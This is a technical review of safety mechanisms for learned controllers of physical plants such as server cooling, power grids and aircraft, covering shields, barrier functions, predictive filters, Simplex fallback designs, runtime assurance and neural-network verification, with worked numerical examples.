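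Software then works backwards from the limit to find the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the controller can always keep the limit. It starts with the safe set, which contains every state that breaks no limit. It removes any state from which every available action could lead out of the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In service, the shield allows only actions that cannot take the system out of the recoverable set.

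The recoverable set can be much smaller than the safe set. Suppose a pedestrian phase holds the side street on red for 20 seconds and cannot be cut short, and the signal then needs 5 seconds of yellow and red before the side street gets its green. If the phase starts when the side street has already waited 70 seconds, the total wait will be 95 seconds. To keep the wait within 90 seconds, the shield therefore blocks the pedestrian phase once the side street has waited more than 65 seconds, even though the wait is still within the limit. A check of the current wait alone would detect the problem too late to fix it.

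The guarantee is exact if the model includes every state that could come next and the detectors measure the current state correctly. Calculating it takes little computation for a traffic signal, but the amount grows quickly with the number of measurements. Ten measurements with 20 levels each give about ten trillion states, so shields of this type suit signals, switches and equipment staging better than large continuous plants.

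### Control barrier functions

Continuous quantities such as temperature allow a simpler test. A control barrier function *h* measures the margin to a limit. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the limit, and the filter lets it shrink by only a fixed fraction α at each step:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$$

Suppose a server room must stay at or below 27°C and is now at 25°C, which leaves a margin of 2°C. If the filter lets the margin shrink by at most a quarter per step, the next margin must be at least 1.5°C, so the next temperature may be at most 25.5°C. If the room warms as much as allowed at each step, the limit then rises to about 25.9°C, then 26.2°C, and approaches 27°C without passing it.

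The filter needs a model to turn this ceiling into a command. Suppose the room warms by 0.02°C per step for each kilowatt by which the heat load exceeds the cooling, and the load is 100 kW. The learned policy proposes 60 kW of cooling, which would take the room to 25.8°C. The filter raises the cooling to 75 kW, the closest command to the proposal that meets the ceiling.

Each source of uncertainty makes the filter stricter. If the load could be 10 kW higher than measured, the room needs 85 kW. If the thermometer could also read 0.2°C too low, the true temperature might be 25.2°C, which leaves a smaller margin and raises the requirement to 87.5 kW. If the plant can deliver only 80 kW, no available command passes the test and the safety guarantee no longer holds. The engineer therefore has to show in advance that a sufficient command exists in every state the filter allows.

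Barrier functions can also guide training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) used one, along with a constrained-training method, to learn which customers to disconnect when a simulated 39-bus grid was close to losing its voltage.

### Predictive safety filters

A test that checks only one step ahead can allow a state from which no later action can prevent a violation. Suppose the same room has 100 kW of cooling, and the heat load will jump from 100 to 150 kW for two steps, starting one step from now. Even at full cooling, the room will warm by 1°C in each of those steps, so it must be no warmer than 25°C when the jump begins to stay within its 27°C limit. The barrier test allows 25.5°C at that point, and the room would then reach 27.5°C.

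A predictive safety filter looks further ahead. It uses the same machinery as model predictive control, but its objective is to change the learned policy's action *a* as little as possible:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0-a\|^2$$

The plan must stay within every limit at all *N* steps, for every disturbance within the stated bound, and must end in a state where a simple, trusted controller can keep the plant within those limits indefinitely. In the example, the filter would raise the cooling from 60 kW to the full 100 kW one step before the surge.

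The filter sends only the first command of its plan and then plans again. If it cannot find a new plan at the next step, it carries out the next command from the old one, which is still valid as long as the disturbance has stayed within its bound. The barrier test has no such fallback. However, the filter needs a forecast, a bound on the forecast's error, and enough computing time to solve an optimization at every step. If the bound is loose, the plant has to prepare for surges that will not happen, which reduces the saving.

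### Filters on simulated plants

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured both how well their system, Safari, prevents overheating and the drawbacks of doing so. Safari first trains a policy to imitate the existing controller, then lets it keep learning while it controls the cooling, with a filter checking its commands. The filter predicts the room temperature over the next 15 minutes and, if it would exceed 32°C, makes the smallest change to the command that prevents this.

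The simplest version of the filter uses a heat balance in which the air's temperature rise is proportional to the heat load divided by the airflow. Suppose air enters at 18°C and warms by 12°C, to 30°C. If the policy proposed cutting the airflow by a third, the air would warm by 18°C, to 36°C. To keep it to about 32°C, the filter could allow a cut of only 14%, allow the full cut but supply air at 14°C, or choose a cut and a supply temperature between these.

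The team compared several controllers in simulation, using workload records from a data center with 4,000 servers:

| Controller | Total power, kW | Violations | Median excess, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 110.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Learned, with a penalty for overheating | 79.5 | 3,446 | 4.5 |
| Learned, with a filter | 81.3 | 42 | 0.7 |
| Learned, with a filter that assumes the steepest past rise in load | 82.2 | 18 | 0.3 |

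The strictest filter removed more than 99% of the violations and gave up about 9% of the power saving. That is a good trade, although the saving seems overstated because the conventional controller used for comparison adjusted only the air temperature, not the airflow. Penalizing violations in the reward worked poorly even with a large margin. In an earlier test with a target of 21°C, 11°C below the limit, some temperatures during training still exceeded the limit by more than 15°C.

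The simulator calculates room temperature with the same kind of heat balance as the filter, so the filter's model had almost the right form by construction. It would not have this advantage in a real server room, which has hot spots. The team also tested filters on a detailed airflow simulation, where the learned controllers saved about 14% compared with PID control, and the better of two filters almost always kept to the limit. But the team had built those filters from runs of an airflow simulation too. Wang and colleagues say that the random heat load makes it difficult to rule out violations, and suggest a standby cooling unit as a final safeguard.

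A filter helps less when it has no good action to substitute. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a filter that simulates each proposed switching action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the filter blocks the action and does nothing instead. After a forced line outage on a 14-bus grid, an unfiltered policy lasted 50 of 200 steps on average, and the same type of policy with the filter lasted 158. The average peak loading was still 114% of the limit with the filter, compared with 121% without it.

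These figures contradict Malik's view that the filter enforces safety regardless of the policy. The policy could only disconnect a line or do nothing, and when an outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing may leave it overloaded. A differently structured policy behind a similar filter lasted all 200 steps with a peak of 85%, and the filter intervened only once every four runs, so most of the improvement came from better proposals. On a larger grid, the unfiltered policy also lasted all 200 steps, so survival there does not show whether the filter helped. Each test used about 20 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

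### Does the filter already contain the model?

Developers often use learning because they have no accurate model of the plant. Skeptics can fairly object that a safety filter needs such a model to guarantee anything, and that an engineer who has one could use it to control the plant directly.

The objection is weaker where the limits are simpler to model than the objective. Safari's filter has to predict only one room temperature, and the team fitted its heat balance by adjusting a single constant. Minimizing power also requires knowing how the chiller, pumps, fans and cooling tower affect one another, which the filter doesn't model. The filter's model can also be crude if it errs on the safe side. A filter that overestimates warming by 1°C wastes some energy but keeps the room safe, whereas an optimizer with the same error could choose the wrong settings all day.

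A simple model can also be easier to fit safely. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the heat balance with a neural network, which predicted overheating poorly when trained only on records from normal, safe operation. Its average error fell below 0.5°C only when the training data included random commands that had overheated the simulated room, and no operator would allow that in a real one. The better version of the heat balance had an average error below 0.9°C using safe records alone, because the same physics applies above and below the temperature limit.

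An average error of 0.9°C is still too large for a guarantee, and the error can be larger on the commands a learned policy chooses. Suppose 100 commands would all produce the same temperature, and the model's forecasts for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The coolest forecast will be about 1.25°C too low on average, so a controller that searches for commands that only just pass the filter will tend to find the ones the model gets wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned predictive models, gives the same reason for not judging a model's safety by its accuracy alone. Engineers should therefore measure a filter's errors on the commands the policy actually proposes.

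The objection is much stronger for transmission grids. The power-flow program that checks a switching action for overloads can also rank every action by its effect, and a simple rule based on this ranking matched or beat learned policies on the smaller benchmark grids. Even if a learned policy supplies a shortlist, the choice of action still depends mostly on the filter's model.

Owners can find out which case they are in by replacing the learned policy with something simpler and keeping the same filter. Malik ran a basic version of this test on the 14-bus grid without outages. Random actions behind the filter lasted 102 steps on average, and the learned policy behind it lasted 188, so the filter alone did not account for the learned policy's performance. A good written rule would be a stricter comparison than random actions. If the rule performs as well as the learned policy behind the same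 filter, the owner can use the rule with the filter and drop the learned policy.

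## Fallback controllers

A fallback controller takes over the whole plant when the learned controller is about to put it in an unsafe state, whereas a safety filter corrects single commands. Google's cooling system and that of Luo and colleagues both return to written rules in this way. Engineers developed the standard arrangement in the 1990s so that factories could install new control software without risking production.

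### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a way to raise its yield. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control program had left, and the last attempt to change the program had stopped the process completely. The usual protection against computer failure, running the same software on three machines and taking a majority vote, does not make such upgrades safe. If engineers upgrade one machine, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, any error caused by a bug in the new software becomes the majority result.

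Simplex keeps a simple old controller running beside the new one. It has four parts:

- The *advanced controller* runs the plant in normal service. It can be a neural network, a complicated program or a person, and nobody has to prove it correct.
- The *trusted controller* is the fallback. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* recommends a well-understood classical controller, designed to be stable over as wide a range as possible even if it performs less well.
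- The *monitor* measures the state of the plant and predicts where the next command would take it.
- The *switching rule* decides which controller's command reaches the equipment.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea of a fallback with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without adding or changing any item, and then check that each adjacent pair is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. For a million items, the slow program could need about 500 billion comparisons, while the check needs only about a million.

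A control command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's switching rule instead rejects a command if it might lead to a state that the trusted controller could not stabilize, and otherwise allows it. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

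This leaves much less to verify, but engineers still have to show that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt or delay the trusted one. A neural network that hangs on a shared computer could use up the processor time that the fallback needs, so Sha and colleagues suggest giving the fallback higher priority. They also built a demonstration in which the audience could insert bugs into software that was balancing a pendulum. Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a process for making semiconductors in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

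### When the monitor has to switch

The switching rule depends on three nested sets of states. Shields also use the safe set and the recoverable set, but here a state is recoverable only if this particular fallback can keep the plant within every limit, starting from that state. The smallest is the trigger set, and the advanced controller keeps control only while the plant's state is inside it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between the safe set and the recoverable set with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is in the safe set because it has not hit anything. But if its brakes can slow it by 8 meters per second every second, it needs about 125 meters to stop, so it has already left the recoverable set. A monitor that trips at the edge of the safe set therefore trips too late. *Runtime Assurance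 Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) calls this design a common error in applied work.

The same calculation applies to a hall full of servers. Suppose the hall can warm by 0.5°C a minute if its cooling fails, and its limit is 27°C. The fallback takes 4 minutes to start its equipment and then stops the warming at once. It must therefore receive the order by 25°C, which is the edge of the recoverable set. If the monitor checks only every 5 minutes, the hall could pass 25°C just after a check, so the switch has to come earlier still. With a maximum warming rate *r*, a fallback delay *d* and a time *p* between checks, the trigger temperature is

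$$T_{\text{trigger}} = T_{\max} - r\,(d+p) = 27 - 0.5\times(4+5) = 22.5\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

A hall at 22.4°C passes one check. It can warm to 24.9°C by the next check, when the monitor triggers the switch to the fallback controller, and to 26.9°C before the fallback acts. If the trigger were set at 27°C, the hall could reach 31.4°C before the fallback acted. Checking every minute would allow a trigger of 24.5°C.

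The margin also removes some of the savings that justified the learned controller. Suppose the old rules hold the hall at 21°C, and each degree above that saves 3% of the cooling energy. Running right up to the limit would save 18%. The monitor allows less:

| Fallback delay | Time between checks | Trigger | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 22.5°C | 4.5% |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 24.5°C | 10.5% |
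| 1 minute | 1 minute | 26.0°C | 15% |

More frequent checks and a faster fallback could therefore be worth more to the owner than a better policy.

The trigger must allow for every other delay too. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, notes that a monitor can use only a fraction of each control cycle because making and executing the controller's decision takes up the rest. Redundant computers add more delay. Sha and colleagues prove that their three-machine version removes a faulty controller within two sampling periods of the fault becoming detectable. With one-minute sampling, allowing for those two minutes would lower the hall's trigger from 24.5 to 24°C.

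The fallback must also be strong enough to undo what the learned policy did, so Al-Eryani requires it to have more control authority than the policy. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to balance simulated pendulums and drones, and set the trigger below the angle at which the backup controller would reach its maximum force. Past that angle, the backup could not push harder as the pendulum fell further, and the proof of stability would no longer hold. A cooling plant has the same problem if its backup chillers can remove only slightly more heat than the servers produce.

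The hall has one temperature and one warming rate, but a real plant has many variables. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) describes finding the recoverable region as a key step in setting the switching condition. Engineers can calculate the region in advance, for example with a barrier function. Checks during operation are then quick, but the calculation becomes intractable for complex plants and tends to give a smaller region than necessary. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback while the plant runs. Before accepting a command, it predicts the next state, simulates the fallback taking over from there, and checks that the plant would stay within its limits and end in a state known to be safe.

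A monitor that simulates each proposed command can let the learned controller run at higher temperatures than a fixed trigger would. Suppose the hall is at 24.8°C and a command would let it warm by 0.1°C a minute. The hall would reach 25.3°C after five minutes and 25.7°C after the fallback's delay, so the monitor accepts the command. A fixed trigger of 22.5°C would have switched to the fallback long before. But the simulation assumes that the cooling keeps working. If the fans failed just after the check, the hall could reach 29.3°C. The fixed trigger is lower because it covers that failure. An owner who replaces it with a simulation has to include the failure in the simulation, which brings back most of the safety margin.

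### Switching back and forth

A monitor that returns control as soon as the plant re-enters the trigger set can cause chattering, in which the two controllers alternate rapidly and wear out equipment. The simplest fix is to set a lower threshold for returning, as a household thermostat does. If the hall switches to the fallback at 24.5°C and back at 23°C, a reading that fluctuates around 24.5°C won't cause repeated switching.

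That may not be enough. Suppose the fallback cools the hall by 0.25°C a minute and a faulty policy warms it by 0.5°C a minute. Ignoring delays, each cycle takes nine minutes, and control switches about 13 times an hour. Luo and colleagues' chillers could start or stop only once in two hours. Such a plant also needs a minimum time under each controller. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) sets such a time for competing AI agents in a mobile network. Its control loop takes an estimated 7 seconds to show the effect of a decision, so the system holds each decision for at least 8 seconds. The test software will not start if the hold is shorter than the delay. In a safety system, the minimum time should restrict only the return to the learned controller and must never delay the switch to the fallback.

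Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this automatic return from a latched one, in which the fallback keeps control until it meets a separate condition or a person resets the system. Latching suits a cooling plant because waiting usually costs only a few hours of savings, and an engineer can find out what went wrong before the policy resumes control. A fast process may have to return control automatically because the fallback is only a brief emergency maneuver.

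Switching controllers can also jolt the equipment. Suppose the fallback is a PI loop with a setpoint of 21°C that has been calculating in the background while the learned controller held the hall at 24°C. Its integral term has been accumulating the 3°C error. At half a percentage point of cooling per degree-minute, one hour adds 90 points, so the fallback would start at nearly full power even though the hall is only slightly too warm. Engineers avoid this by setting the integral term at the moment of transfer so that the fallback's first command matches the last one sent.

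For planned upgrades, Sha and colleagues use a slower procedure. The new software first receives live data while the system monitors its output without using it. Once the output settles, the system switches from the old software to the new. The same procedure also suits the return from a fallback to a learned controller. An emergency switch cannot wait for the output to settle, so the fallback must always be ready. Hobbs and colleagues mention that blending the two controllers' commands near the boundary could also soften the change. A blend needs its own safety analysis, however, because the proof for the fallback covers only the fallback's own commands.

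### Fallbacks that decay

While a learned controller works well, its fallback sits idle. During that time a backup valve can seize, someone can replace a chiller without updating the fallback's rules, or a sensor that only the fallback uses can drift. These faults don't affect daily operation, so nobody notices them until the monitor switches to the fallback.

Regular tests shorten the time that such faults stay hidden. Suppose the fallback develops a disabling fault about once every five years, and a test always finds it. The fallback would be out of order about 9% of the time with yearly tests and less than 1% of the time with monthly tests. A plant that already runs the old rules on some days to measure the savings doesn't need separate tests, provided that those days include hot ones, because a fallback that works in mild weather may fail in the heat.

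The plant can also change so suddenly that no test schedule helps. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may not work correctly after a physical failure, because its design assumes the plant has not changed. In the hall, a broken cooling unit could raise the maximum warming rate from 0.5 to 0.8°C a minute. With checks every minute, the trigger would have to fall from 24.5 to 23°C, and a monitor still using the old trigger would switch too late. The monitor must therefore track which equipment is working as well as the hall's temperature.

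### Neural and black-box versions

The advanced controller in the original Simplex design can be a neural network, because the design never relied on understanding that controller. Al-Eryani credits Phan and colleagues with extending Simplex to neural controllers. *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, including Sha, 2025) pairs a high-performance "student" based on reinforcement learning with a high-assurance "teacher", and adds a coordinator between them.

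Mehmood and colleagues removed the need to verify the fallback in advance by making the safety decision at run time, which allows the fallback to be a black box. Hobbs and colleagues explain how this can work. The black box only proposes recovery plans, and a monitor simulates each plan before relying on it. The monitor accepts the learned controller's next command only if it has confirmed a plan for the state that would follow. If the black box cannot find such a plan, the plant carries out the last confirmed one, as with a predictive safety filter, so the plant still has a fallback if the black box fails.

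When the fallback is a black box, the case for its safety depends on the simulation and on the state in which each plan ends. A black box can find recoveries that a simple rule would miss, so the system can recover from more states. But an error in the simulation of the hall affects both the decision to accept a command and the plan meant to correct it if it goes wrong. A verified fallback that reacts to measurements is less vulnerable because feedback corrects for some of the model's errors. There is little reason to replace a simple fallback that already allows enough room to operate.

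*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA (2024), expresses Simplex as a template in a formal language. Designs built from the template, including those with black-box parts, inherit its safety properties by construction. These guarantees hold only if the facts an engineer supplies about the plant are correct. Haroon and colleagues checked numerically whether their backup controller was stable on each simulated plant, and it failed on the most complex, a three-dimensional drone. The flights in the main test were still safe because the backup never had to act. Owners should therefore not treat an empty activation log as evidence that a fallback works.

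### Ground-collision avoidance and ASTM F3269

Aviation engineers call this family of designs runtime assurance. The best evidence from operational use also comes from aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

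Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It always recovers the same way, by rolling the wings level and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity. A computer could often find a gentler escape, but engineers can test one fixed maneuver thoroughly and pilots already know it from training.

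The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked preventing collisions last of three priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not act during landing or refueling, or when one of its own supporting systems has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. This order of priorities made the system acceptable to pilots. One pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

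The automatic recovery therefore had to start late enough not to annoy pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

Plant operators can also lose patience with an early trigger. A monitor that checks a hall every minute makes about 526,000 checks a year, so one false alarm in 10,000 checks would cause about one unnecessary switch to the fallback controller each week. After a few months, someone may well raise the trigger or disable the monitor, which would reduce or remove the safety benefit of switching early.

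The F-16 system is evidence that a fallback can rescue an aircraft from an unreliable human pilot. But pilots rarely steer toward the ground deliberately, whereas a policy trained to save energy may spend much of its time near a limit, which would test the monitor far more often.

ASTM, an international standards body, turned the general design into F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The first version was based on Simplex, with a monitor that switches to a recovery function. The second also allows filters that adjust commands instead of replacing the controller. This approach appeals to manufacturers because they can concentrate conventional verification on the monitor, switch and recovery functions, which are much simpler than the function they guard.

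The standard also covers aircraft with several recovery functions, which can conflict. An aircraft might need to climb to avoid the ground and turn to avoid a no-fly zone. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may enter the no-fly zone. An integrated design looks for a maneuver that avoids both but costs more to develop. The hall could face a similar conflict if overheating required full cooling while an overloaded power cable required switching the chillers off. Someone has to decide which danger takes priority before the learned controller goes into service.

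### Replacing the learned part freely

If the fallback and monitor guarantee safety whatever the learned controller does, an owner could retrain or replace that controller without repeating the safety case. Hobbs and colleagues wrote in their tutorial that changing the primary controller does not require repeating safety verification, but they cautioned that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in that controller.

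Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out mathematically when the promise holds. Their first finding is that a monitor that tests proposals one at a time may not be enough. Suppose the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands. If a policy proposes one unsafe command, the risk is 5%. If it keeps proposing different ones until the monitor accepts, and the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe command gets through is

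$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

after ten tries, and 92% after fifty. The policy does not need to be malicious, since many planners retry after a rejection. A new version that retries more often could make the plant less safe even though the monitor has not changed.

The monitor should work out the full set of permitted commands, with no unsafe ones in it, and then accept only commands from that set. The learned controller then can't get an unsafe command accepted by trying repeatedly. It must also have no other route to the equipment. Waiving the check when the learned controller reports high confidence would break this condition, because a bad controller can also report high confidence. Engineers also need to prove, at the design stage, that the fallback and the permitted commands together keep the plant safe.

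Under these conditions, the chance of a violation over the whole period is at most the sum of the monitor's risks at each step plus the remaining risk in the design-stage proof. This limit is the same for every learned controller, including one swapped in halfway through, though a poor controller triggers the fallback more often and saves less.

The limit can still be too loose to be useful. A plant that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, so a one-in-a-million risk at each decision adds up to about 10% a year. Wan and colleagues recommend putting all the statistics into one estimate of the plant's state, with a stated chance of being wrong at any time during the period, and making the rest of the check a fixed calculation. The yearly risk is then that chance plus the risk in the design-stage proof.

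Their second theorem concerns plants whose sensors do not reveal everything. Suppose a hall is safe with reduced airflow unless a floor vent is blocked, and no sensor can tell the two cases apart. A monitor that permits the reduction 90% of the time in a healthy hall must then also permit it 90% of the time in the blocked one. In general,

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

where α is the chance of permitting an unsafe command in the dangerous case, β is the chance of refusing a good one in the healthy case, and δ measures how well the sensors separate the two, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If a new sensor raised δ to 0.3 and the monitor still permitted 90% of the good reductions, α would still be at least 60%. No cleverer monitor can escape this with the same sensors.

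If the sensors can't detect a blocked vent, replacing the old policy may be unsafe without anyone noticing. If the old policy never reduced the airflow far enough for a blockage to matter, its years of safe operation would not show that a new policy is safe, and the new policy might reduce the airflow that far in its first week. The owner can design the system so that the vent can't become blocked, permit only airflows that are safe whether or not it is blocked, or switch to the fallback controller. The last two options use more energy, so a better sensor may pay for itself.

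Simplex is a special case of this theory, with one proposal at a time and a fully measured state. The theory assumes a single gate between the learned controller and the equipment. A building with separate gates for chillers, fans and windows would need further analysis, because commands that are safe separately may be unsafe together. All of these designs also depend on the monitor receiving reliable measurements.

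The wrapper in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses a learned component to decide when to switch controllers. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each state. The wrapper keeps this critic after training. At every step, it uses the critic's estimate and a random number to choose between the learned policy and a fallback that is known to reach a goal and stay there. It needs no model of the plant and solves no optimization, so it is easy to add to a finished policy. Malaniya and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal. In four simulated tasks, it performed well and reached the goal as often as was possible.

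The guarantee applies only to the state that the system eventually reaches. For example, the wrapper could ensure that a building returns to a comfortable temperature, but it does not prevent the temperature from passing a limit on the way. It therefore cannot replace the monitor in the server hall, though it could sit above one and might reduce how often the monitor has to act.

### Plants that cannot stop

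A traffic signal can switch to flashing when its conflict monitor trips, and many machines can switch off. Sha and colleagues included a safety controller for plants that are dangerous to stop. This fallback has to keep the plant running, possibly for hours.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its fallback controller must keep it safe while it is moving. Hobbs and colleagues describe recoveries that put an aircraft into a circle it can keep flying or move a spacecraft to a safe orbit. These work only while the fuel lasts, so the recoverable set has to account for the fuel remaining.

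For a power grid, the equivalent is keeping generation and demand balanced, and the fuel is reserve capacity. Suppose a learned controller dispatches generators, and a conventional program needs five minutes to take over. If demand can rise by 20 MW a minute and the largest generator supplies 250 MW, the grid must always hold at least 350 MW of fast reserve to cover rising demand during the handover and the loss of that generator. A learned controller that held only 200 MW to save money would cause no trouble on ordinary days, but if the largest generator failed, the fallback would have too little power to restore the balance. The learned controller must therefore keep the full reserve during normal operation, which removes some of the saving, just as the temperature margin does in the hall.

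Besides having reserves, the grid must deliver power to the right places without overloading lines or disrupting the voltage. Each line failure changes the recoverable set, so operators would have to recalculate it after every outage, quickly enough to use the result. Malik's simulations of overloaded lines showed that doing nothing is not a safe substitute. Disconnecting customers only limits the damage, and in Spain it did not stop the collapse.

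For tasks that take seconds, there may be no time to detect a fault and switch controllers. A safer design keeps the fixed controller running all the time and lets the learned one add only a small correction. If the correction is capped at 30 MW and the fixed controller always keeps more than 30 MW in reserve, beyond what it needs for other disturbances, it can cancel the worst correction without a handover. The cap also limits how much the learned controller can help in an emergency.

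## Testing and proving the safety of a trained network

Safety filters and fallbacks limit what a policy can do, regardless of how it works internally. If developers freeze the policy, engineers can also examine it before it runs a plant. They can try to prove that no input in a stated range leads to a forbidden result, or run the policy many times and count the failures. A proof covers inputs that no test would reach, but it holds only for the system as modeled. Engineers can run tests on the real plant, but ruling out rare failures this way would take impractically long.

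### Carrying bounds through the layers

Formal verification of a network *f* starts with a set of inputs *X* and a set of permitted outputs *F*. The aim is to prove that

$$f(x)\in F \quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

Testing cannot prove that a network is safe for every input, because even one continuous input has infinitely many possible values. A verifier instead calculates the range of values each layer can produce from the ranges in the layer before.

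Suppose a network has one input and two neurons. The input *x* is how many degrees a room is above its target, from 0 to 2, and the output *y* is how many degrees the controller lowers the chilled-water setpoint. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

This network lowers the setpoint by as much as the room is too warm, up to 1°C. An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5°C. Interval bounds put *h*₁ between 0 and 2 and *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The 1.5°C limit holds, but this calculation doesn't prove it. The upper bound combines *h*₁ = 2 with *h*₂ = 0, which no input can produce together, because the first requires a room 2°C too warm and the second requires a room at most 1°C too warm.

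One remedy is to split the input range. From 0 to 1, from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2, the same method gives upper bounds of 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which proves the limit. Another is to carry formulas in *x* through the network instead of plain numbers. ReLU(*z*) is never below α*z* for any slope α between 0 and 1, so

$$y\le x-\alpha(x-1)\le 2-\alpha$$

With α = 0 the bound is 2, no better than before. With α = 1 it is 1, the true maximum.

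*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) explains how CROWN, a leading family of tools, combines these ideas. The basic version picks the slopes by a fixed rule, α-CROWN tunes them, and β-CROWN splits undecided neurons into an "on" case and an "off" case. With enough time, splitting can answer every question about a ReLU network. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could in principle produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

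### What verifiers can solve

Much of this research developed around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system periodically advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 GB, which are too large for older avionics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposal to replace the tables with 45 neural networks that approximate them in about 3 MB. A verifier would typically check whether a network can ever report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

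Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The standard set of 186 questions about them once took from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per question. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, also did well on much larger networks:

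| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Optimal power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

"Solved" means that the verifier either proved the property or found an input that breaks it. The number of parameters doesn't predict difficulty well, because difficulty also depends on the network's structure and the range of inputs covered. A policy that takes 50 sensor readings could be quite feasible to verify over a narrow range around normal operation, but much harder to verify over every combination of weather and load. A proof applies only to the weights it was made for, so a plant that retrained its network daily would have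 to rerun the verifier daily.

Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, made no such errors and came second. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require each tool to output a proof that other software can check.

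### From the network to the loop

A bound on a network's output does not show that the plant is safe. Suppose each degree by which the two-neuron network lowers the water setpoint cools the room by 0.5°C per step, while outside heat warms it by *w*, which is between 0 and 0.4°C:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.5\,y_t+w_t$$

If the room starts between 0 and 1°C too warm, *y* equals *x*, so the next value is 0.5*x* + *w*, which is at most 0.9, and the room always stays within that range. But if *w* can reach 0.6°C, the next value can be 1.1. The network's output is then at its maximum of 1, which removes only 0.5°C per step. The room therefore warms by 0.1°C per step for as long as the heat lasts, even though the proof that *y* stays below 1.5 is still correct.

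Reachability analysis extends this calculation to larger systems. It combines the network with a model of the plant and computes every state the loop can reach from a set of starting states. Loose bounds are a bigger problem here because each step starts from the enlarged result of the last one. With *w* at most 0.4°C, plain intervals would put the room's next value as high as 1.4, because they combine the warmest room with no cooling.

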